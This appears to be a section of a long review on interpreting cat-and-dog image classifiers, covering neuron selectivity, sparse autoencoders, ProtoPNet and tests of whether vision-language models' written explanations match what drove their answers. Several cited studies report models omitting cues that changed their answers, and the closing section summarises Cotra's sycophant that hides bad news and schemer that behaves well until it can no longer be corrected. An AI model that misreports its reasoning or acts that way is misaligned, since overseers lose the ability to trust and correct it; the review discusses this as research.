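Some neurons do respond mainly to one class. A common measure of this class selectivity is

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 2/4 = 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons by adding selectivity to the loss:

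loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. Penalising them raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photos. On CIFAR-10, which includes cats and dogs, selectivity could fall to 40% of its usual level with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every network tested.

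In Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos compare selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class such as cats, to a car's exhaust, which correlates with the car's speed but doesn't propel it. They argue that if a network can recognise cats just as well without cat neurons, researchers shouldn't explain networks by looking for them. Less selective networks were also more robust to blur and noise, but more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

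A network can separate cats from dogs with neurons that each barely distinguish them, so someone who examines the neurons individually may find almost nothing. Suppose each of 500 neurons has an average activation of 1.02 for cats and 0.98 for dogs, a selectivity of 0.02. Their sum then averages 510 for cats and 490 for dogs. If each neuron varies independently by about 0.2 from photo to photo, the sum varies by only about 4.5, so a cut-off at 500 classifies nearly 99% of photos correctly.

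The experiment is weaker evidence against detectors for parts of the animal. A neuron for pointed ears would respond to cats, foxes and some dogs, so it could have low selectivity and still be easy to interpret. Since ordinary training produces selective neurons, an ordinary classifier may also use them even if another network could work without them.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions spread over many neurons, a researcher needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large sample of a layer's activations, without labels. It approximates each list of activations x as

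x ≈ Dz + b

The columns of D are the learned directions, often called a dictionary, and z says how much of each direction to use. D usually has several times as many columns as the layer has neurons, but nearly all the entries of z are zero for any one input. A small network computes z from x, and training minimises

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λ × sum of the entries of z

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions. In the example with two neurons, the car's activations are −0.5 and −0.87. A dictionary with one direction per neuron would need two entries of z to describe them, with a total size of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the car direction needs one entry, equal to 1. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary with the car in it. (Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few entries.)

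In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of each layer. The curve detectors were a good test because Olah's group had already studied them thoroughly. The known curve detectors leave gaps, angles at which none of them responds strongly. Some directions in Gorton's dictionary matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

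The method also split some mixed neurons into separate features. One neuron responds to boundaries between areas, especially those with fur on one side. The dictionary split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A classifier could use these two features differently when it compares a cat with a dog, and that difference would not be visible from the neuron alone.

Another neuron responds to curves at two very different angles. The dictionary split it into one direction for each curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on using many directions, the third direction weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the mixed direction was a flaw in the dictionary. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples. In two of the five layers, the dictionary covered only filters of one size. Later checks showed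 that many features are spread across filter sizes, so the dictionary probably missed some.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied the middle layers, where many of the animal features are. Its sparse autoencoders learned dictionaries with 16 entries per neuron and used 32 entries at a time. The dictionaries contained directions for animals facing left or right, animals in one part of the picture, body parts, and particular kinds of dog.

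Bozoukov traced connections by removing a feature, finding the activations that changed most in the next layer, and looking for the feature most similar to them. In one path, features for animals facing left and animals facing right both lead to a feature for animals' faces. That feature leads to one for fluffy white dog fur and two for dogs' legs. The path resembles the dog-head circuit, which also handles the two directions separately before combining them. But this is only one example, and without the size of each effect, it isn't clear how much of the fur feature's activation comes from the face feature.

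### Whether the dictionaries contain the right features

A dictionary can reproduce a layer's activations well and still contain the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, some much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common. If the same holds for photos, a dictionary could miss a feature that is rare but determines the label in the photos where it appears.

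Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two language models, Gemma and Llama. They compared these autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some of the numbers at random values or kept them close to those values.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted to random values or near them |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of the features predict their activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
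| Finding a known concept in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change through the features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results cast doubt on the tests as well as the dictionaries, because a dictionary can score well on all four tests without having learned the network's own features. However, even the mildest restriction lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, so a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The networks tested process text, so the numbers don't carry over directly to photos.

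For photos, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared dictionaries with labels written by people. One collection has bird photos labelled with details such as the pattern of the belly, and the other has everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the same photos, and scored the match as

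F₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 50 birds have striped bellies and a feature is active on 30 of them and on 20 other birds, the score is 60 / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.6.

A feature may match a label just because the two often occur together, so Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of photos that differ in one detail. For example, an image generator changed a bird's plain breast to a spotted one and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40 of 100 pairs and wrongly switch off in 5, their net change is 0.35. If the "plain" features switch off in 30 and wrongly switch on in 5, their net change is −0.25. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.60.

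Trained dictionaries passed this test to some degree, while an untrained one and random activations scored almost zero. Dictionaries therefore look more promising for vision than the language results suggest. But three commonly used scores did not reliably separate trained from untrained dictionaries, and one was higher for the untrained dictionary.

Larger dictionaries were not always better. On the bird photos, one type of dictionary matched the human labels more closely as it grew to 2,048 entries, but its response to the edited photos peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Every dictionary also matched the bird labels much less well than a weighted sum trained directly on the network's activations. The network evidently encodes the labeled details, but the dictionaries isolate only some of them as separate features.

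*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) tested whether a description of a feature is enough to predict its activations. A language model read captions of small areas of photos, along with a feature's activation in each area, and guessed what the feature detects. It then used that guess to predict the feature's activations in other photos. Across 27 combinations of dictionary, network and photo collection, the dictionaries reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the network's activations, but the average correlation between predicted and actual feature activations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43.

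Some of the shortfall may come from the captions, which leave out much of what is in the picture. A check with 16 people agreed moderately with the language model (a correlation of 0.62), but it covered only two features and 14 usable images, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong. The two features, found in bird photos, were "branches" and "water", so a dictionary trained on photos of animals can contain clear features that aren't part of the animal.

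### Different dictionaries from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that training a dictionary again from a different random start often produces a different list of features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for part of the Llama 3 language model, only 30% reappeared. If a dictionary listed the network's own features, the lists should be roughly the same. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the network really uses.

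Two directions can look different and have similar effects, or look alike and have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the features do in two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each feature with the most similar one in a second dictionary, as far as a one-to-one pairing allowed. He then removed each feature separately and measured how the transformer's output changed:

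error = total of ‖second change − first change‖² / total of ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size, the error is exactly 0.25.

| Network and layer | Features in dictionary | Features active per patch | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
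| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li used a second dictionary with random directions, so trained dictionaries find something real about these networks. But how much they agree depends heavily on the settings. Doubling the number of features at layer 11 of DINOv2 lowered the share of pairs that passed from 70% to 41%.

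Simple splitting, where a feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another, accounts for few of the failures. When Li replaced the single match with a fitted combination of features from the second dictionary, the number of passing pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560 in the best case.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear from one dictionary to the next carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the network's predictions. The other features have little effect individually, but they fall within small groups of dimensions that do reappear. Different dictionaries seem to divide the same groups of dimensions in different ways.

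### Curves as one continuous structure

Fel and colleagues propose treating such a region as the feature. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, groups the directions of a dictionary into blocks and chooses which blocks to use:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … with only a few blocks active

Each Dᵢ is now a block of several directions, and zᵢ is a short list of numbers. The overall magnitude of these numbers shows how strongly the feature is present, and their values give a position within the feature. In a photo of a rabbit, an ordinary dictionary had one feature for the ears and another for the face. The face block covered the same area as the ordinary face feature, but the nose and eyes had different positions within the block.

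The curve detectors show what difference this makes. A curve's angle θ can take any value from 0 to 360 degrees. Imagine that a layer stores the angle as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which fix a point on a circle. A detector for curves near some preferred angle p can then compute

activation = ReLU(cos(θ − p) − 0.5)

Since cos(θ − p) = cos p cos θ + sin p sin θ, each detector can take a weighted sum of the two stored numbers, cos θ and sin θ, then add a bias and apply a ReLU. It responds to angles within 60 degrees of p. A curve at 30 degrees produces an output of 0.37 in a detector with p = 0 and zero in one with p = 90. A network could have ten such detectors or a hundred, and all of them would use the same two numbers.

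In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found a single block that stays active for curves at every angle, while each neuron or ordinary dictionary feature responds to only some of those angles. They allowed the block 16 dimensions and measured how its activations changed as a drawn curve turned. Three wave patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The largest (59%) completes one cycle per full turn, like the circle above. The second (18%) repeats every 180 degrees, and the third (12%) every 120 degrees. They conclude that the known curve neurons all read from this one structure.

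On this account, Gorton's "missing" detectors are more slices of the same circle, and a larger dictionary would produce more of them. This would also explain why dictionaries differ. One could cut the circle at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and another at 30, 90 and 150, so few of their features would match even though both describe the same structure.

Fel and colleagues say that some curve neurons respond equally to opposite angles because they read from the second pattern, which repeats every 180 degrees. Gorton had interpreted a neuron with two preferred angles as representing two separate features in superposition. If the angles are opposite, the neuron could instead represent a single feature that doesn't depend on which way the curve faces.

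These findings are consistent with the original measurements of the curve detectors (Nick Cammarata, who helped discover them, co-wrote both studies), but they weaken the claim by Olah and colleagues that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions. For curves, the unit appears to be the whole circle, and the individual neurons are samples from it. The separate neurons for dogs' heads facing left and right might likewise be samples from a continuous range of head positions, but the new analysis of InceptionV1 covers only curves.

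Fel and colleagues also looked for regions in DINOv3, a recent transformer trained without labels. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used about three on average. Blocks of two to four directions also described the activations in the fewest bits, partly because there are fewer items to list. Choosing 40 single directions out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits, whereas choosing 10 blocks of four out of 1,000 takes about 78, though the numbers inside each block add to that total.

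One block tracked how much sunlight fell on an object. When the researchers moved an artificial sun around computer models of a rabbit, a cow, a teapot and other objects, the block followed the true brightness whatever the object was. This evidence is useful because they could set the lighting exactly, which nobody can do for a quality such as how catlike an ear is.

In a test with artificial data, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each hidden feature, compared with 53% for an ordinary dictionary. The researchers built the data from curved regions, the structure their method assumes, so the comparison shows what happens if that assumption is right. They call the assumption a model and "not the last word", and expect language and video to need other kinds of unit.

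### From directions to "cat" or "dog"

For a classifier that ends in a weighted sum, the last step from features to a label is easy to compute. If w holds the weights on the activations, then substituting the dictionary for x gives

score ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

where d₁ is the first direction and w · d₁ is its effect on the score per unit. Take the two neurons that stored a cat, a dog and a car, and suppose the weights in favour of "cat" are 2 and −1. The cat direction then has an effect of 2, the dog direction −1.87 and the car direction −0.13. The neurons give a misleading impression of the car. It contributes −1 through the first neuron and +0.87 through the second, so it looks like strong evidence in both directions, although it hardly affects the score.

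The studies of dictionaries and blocks described here do not make this calculation for cats and dogs. Gorton's features come from early layers, far from any label, and Bozoukov's path ends at features for dogs' fur and legs. Fel and colleagues picked the block that best indicated each ImageNet class. It indicated the class better than any single direction did, but that is a correlation. They did change blocks in SDXL, but SDXL is an image generator, and moving within a block for pretzels changed the pretzel in the picture. The transformer circuits that Kim and colleagues traced do reach a label, but it is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as "Granny Smith", and not a choice between "cat" and "dog".

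The calculation for a cat and dog classifier would also have to account for what the dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary misses 10% of the variation in the activations, the missing part still passes through the weights and could determine the label when the cat and dog scores are close. A feature that seemed to decide the label would also need checking in a second dictionary, because in Li's tests between 30% and 88% of the matched pairs had clearly different effects when removed.

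## Whether a short explanation exists, and whether one is needed

Even a perfect dictionary of features would have thousands of entries, each with its own effect on the label. Researchers disagree about whether a much shorter description of how a network tells cats from dogs is possible, and about whether anyone needs one. Some think people can understand the training procedure but not its result. Others want to learn something about the animals themselves, or would rather build classifiers that people can follow from the start. Some newer models can also generate text explaining a label, but in tests from 2025 and 2026, that text often left out cues that had changed the models' answers.

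### How far a network can be compressed

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that nobody can say how a trained network labels an image "cat" or "dog" except by pointing to its weights and arithmetic. They think an explanation must be compact to count as understanding. The code that defines and trains an image classifier is compact enough, at under 100 lines, but the millions of weights it produces are not.

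Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, because any small set leaves out many rules that matter. Lillicrap and Kording think image recognition is more like Go, because most of the information in a classifier comes from the world, which is complicated.

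As a made-up example, suppose a few good rules for telling cats from dogs leave an error rate of 7%, and each further rule corrects 1% of the remaining mistakes. Reducing the error rate to 1% would take 194 more rules. The history of the task looks a little like this. The Oxford group's two face models labelled about 93% of the Asirra photos correctly, while the program that reached 98.9% used a large network and more suitable training photos.

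When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet had mostly stalled at about 100,000 parameters. Those parameters would fill a 200-page book at 500 numbers to a page, and Lillicrap and Kording add that people can't understand the shrunken networks either. These networks sort images into 1,000 classes, so a network with only two labels might shrink further. But a short rule for telling cats from dogs might not describe how a particular network does it, because the network could be using different evidence.

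On this view, people can understand the arrangement of layers, the loss, the learning rule and the source of the photos. This knowledge is useful in practice. For example, Hermann and colleagues found that training on larger pieces of each photo makes a network classify by shape more often, so people can predict the effect of that change without knowing what any neuron does.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact description of trained networks. They say a good one would let programmers write a powerful image classifier without training it. Olah's group wrote curve detectors this way, but not a detector for dog heads.

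Networks also sometimes become simpler as they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at that point. The best-known cases involve arithmetic, where a short rule exists, so they are weak evidence that there is a short rule for telling cats from dogs.

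### What a scientist wants to know

In *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which Scientific American reprinted from Nature in 2016, the CERN physicist Vincenzo Innocente says he is "not satisfied with just distinguishing cats from dogs" and that a scientist wants to be able to state the difference. This is a question about the animals as well as the network, because a complete account of a classifier that relied on sofas would explain all its answers without showing how cats differ from dogs.

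Andrea Vedaldi, who worked on the Oxford pet classifier, gives an example in which not knowing what a network uses would matter more. A network trained on old mammograms might recognise signs of future cancer that doctors don't know about. Even if the network was very accurate, a healthy woman would then have to decide about surgery without knowing what her risk factor was.

Other researchers in the article doubt that people can put every such difference into words. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat says that doctors can give some reasons for a diagnosis, but that it takes 20 years to make a good one because the information isn't in books. The machine learning researcher Pierre Baldi says that people trust their own brains without knowing how they work.

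The article also describes a case where a short explanation was enough. In 1991, Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a military vehicle, but the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. He tested the network on many images and discovered that it had been using roadside grass to find the direction of the road. "It follows the grass" leaves out nearly everything in the weights, but it explains the swerve and predicts trouble wherever the grass stops. Someone who wants to know when a classifier will fail may therefore need a much shorter explanation than someone who wants to rebuild it.

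### Whether people can say how they recognise a cat

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, objects to asking networks for reasons. MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a copy of a WIRED article, quotes him as saying this means "forcing them to make up a story". People can't explain how their brains reach decisions, and he thinks the same is true of networks.

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science and philosophy, makes a related argument in Communications of the ACM. She asks why anyone would expect a dog classifier to contain a node for "wet nose" or "ears". People who name those features may be using the dog's gait or the tilt of its head instead. She concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided.

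That conclusion goes too far, since Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to whiskers and dogs' heads. Her point about people is stronger, but other people can still find out what someone relies on. Geirhos and colleagues showed people altered pictures and found, without asking for their reasons, that they nearly always follow shape.

The same method can distinguish a good explanation of a network from a made-up one. Olah and Shan Carter noticed that one of the synthetic pictures their network associated with sharks looked like the seams of a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a photo of a whale, and the network labelled the whale a shark. But Olah warns in the same article that researchers may fool themselves by looking for familiar concepts and easy explanations.

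### Reasons that models give in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so it can label a photo and explain the label. If Hinton's objection is right, the explanation may have little to do with what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by finding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran the test closest to telling cats from dogs. They asked 12 models to classify birds in Waterbirds, where the background can mislead them, and celebrities' hair colour in CelebA, where the person's gender can mislead them. Another model, GPT-4.1, read the written reasoning and judged whether the background or gender was part of the reason for the answer. The table shows four of the models.

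| Model | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, unusual background | Reasoning relies on background | CelebA, usual pairing | CelebA, unusual pairing | Reasoning relies on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 97% | 49% | 41% | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 0% |

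Across all 12 models, the rate was 41% to 94% for the background and never above 1% for gender, although many explanations mentioned gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models state a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Water is a sensible clue to a waterbird, but gender is a poor reason to call someone blond. If so, a model might mention a dog's lead but not the brightness of its fur.

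Gender also had a smaller effect than the background on most models, so there was less to report. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two effects were fairly similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But no photo appeared both with and without its cue, so the test doesn't show which individual answers the cue changed.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, compared the same images with and without a cue. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, about the colours of shapes, and kept 50 scenes that it got right without help. Then they marked a wrong answer in each image. The model chose the marked answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks.

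When the researchers added a written hint suggesting the same wrong answer as the marks, the model followed the cues in 49 scenes. Its explanations mentioned cues more often than before, but its answers got worse. Only 6 of the 49 explanations mentioned neither cue, though 35 mentioned the written hint but not the marks. Asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't help it resist them. On 40 matched scenes, the number of unacknowledged errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the suggested wrong answer 39 times.

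Nobody normally writes hints on pet photos. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead used an editing program to remove one object from each photo, then compared a model's answers to the same question before and after:

shift = ½ × sum of the changes in probability, ignoring their signs

If removing a collar lowered "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raised "dog" from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift would be 0.3. The researchers measured whether explanations were more likely to mention objects that caused a large shift. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, eight open models averaged 0.20 and 0.13 on two photo collections when they reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards.

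Measurement noise may account for some of this weakness. For one model, the researchers also ran the editing program with instructions to change nothing. When that model reasoned first, the average shift was still 0.079, compared with 0.138 when an object disappeared. Such noise would weaken the relation even if the explanations were accurate.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, tested models' explanations by editing the image feature that each model gave as its reason. One model cited the strings as its reason for identifying a racket. When they replaced the strings with a solid surface, it gave the same answer and still cited the strings. A model passes if its new answer fits the edited image and its new explanation no longer cites the missing feature. It may keep its answer if other evidence supports it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of six models, at 0.60, and the others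 scored 0.44 to 0.57. With a different model as the judge, Gemini's score fell to 0.54. A model may also fail because it overlooked the edit, not because it misreported its reasons.

Asking a model for a more formal explanation can make its labels less accurate. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four models one or five labelled photos per class and asked them to classify another. The photos included the Oxford pets. The models were right 93.8% of the time when they gave only a label and 90.1% when they also had to define the classes in formal logic, a difference of about 15 answers over the 416 trials in each condition.

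### Classifiers built to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the classifier, as some heat maps are. In an interpretable model, the explanation is meant to be the calculation that produced the label.

For images, the best-known attempt is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop and which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced. It classifies a photo by comparing parts of it with patches from the training photos, called prototypes:

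1. A convolutional network turns a photo 224 pixels wide into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of activations at each of the 49 positions.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length, taken from the training patch that best matches what the network learned.
3. The program computes the squared distance d between the prototype and the list at each position, by adding up the squared differences.
4. It converts the smallest distance into a similarity score, which is high when d is small.
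5. A final weighted sum combines the scores into a total for each class.

The similarity score is

similarity = ln[ (d + 1) / (d + ε) ]

where ε is a very small number, say 0.0001. Suppose the prototype for a cat's ear is (0.8, 0.1) and the closest position in a new photo has activations (0.9, 0.2). Then d is 0.02 and the similarity is 3.9. If the closest match to a dog's muzzle has a distance of 0.5, its similarity is 1.1. With a weight of 1 for each, "cat" beats "dog" by 2.8, which gives a probability of 94%. The program can then show the user the matching part of the photo beside the stored ear.

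Chen, Li and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined did about as well as some of the best deep networks. Training a ProtoPNet requires only a label for each photo, whereas the Oxford group's annotators had to draw boxes around heads.

ProtoPNet's last step is readable, but its comparisons depend on activations that nobody designed. Two patches can have similar activations without looking alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the slight distortions from JPEG compression could lead ProtoPNet to make matches that made no sense to people. The displayed patch may also be misleading. Each position in the grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its activations usually depend on a much larger area, so something outside the "ear" could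 affect the match.

Even when two patches look alike, the user can't tell which similarity the classifier used. A match between two ears might depend on their shape, their colour or the fur. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address this by showing several training patches for each prototype. If the patches show different parts of different animals in the same shade of grey, the prototype probably represents the colour. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of each prototype, but this is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that readable classifiers were meant to avoid.

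### Why AI safety writers use classifiers as an example

Image classifiers are a simple example of a program whose rules nobody wrote, so writers on AI safety often use them to introduce the problem. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes AI systems as "trained, not built".

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra illustrates this with imaginary objects called thneebs, shown in examples that are all red and all the same shape. Asked whether the thneeb is an object of that shape in another colour or a red object of another shape, most people would choose by shape, but a network would probably choose the red one. Cotra says that nobody really knows why colour is easier for networks to learn, though the research on simplicity bias and gradient starvation offers part of an answer. She also points out that the network has made no logical error,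 because a rule based on colour fits the examples as well as one based on shape.

Some of the real-life stories used to make this point are unreliable. AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* rejects two popular ones as accounts of real failures: the husky classifier, which its creators trained badly on purpose, and an old tale about a network meant to detect tanks. It accepts two others, in which networks trained to tell a person's gender from iris texture relied heavily on mascara, and a commercial skin cancer tool responded to the purple marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots.

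Cotra considers such mistakes harmless in themselves, but thinks similar ones could be dangerous in much more capable systems trained to win human approval. One type of system, which she calls a sycophant, pursues approval by any means, including hiding bad news. Another, a schemer, develops a different goal during training, realises that people are training it, and behaves well until they can no longer correct it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a more technical version of the argument, in which future systems learn to deceive people and seek power.

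The classifier supports the first step of this argument, that good results in training don't reveal which rule a system has learned. It provides no evidence for the later steps, which require a system with goals and some understanding of its own situation. Cotra reports that optimists doubt whether advanced models will have long-term goals, and that some find her comparison with people misleading. A cat and dog classifier also can't behave well just because someone is checking it, so an experimenter who shows it a picture of a dog on a sofa sees the same mistake a user would. A schemer, however, might recognise the test and give the answer the experimenter wanted.
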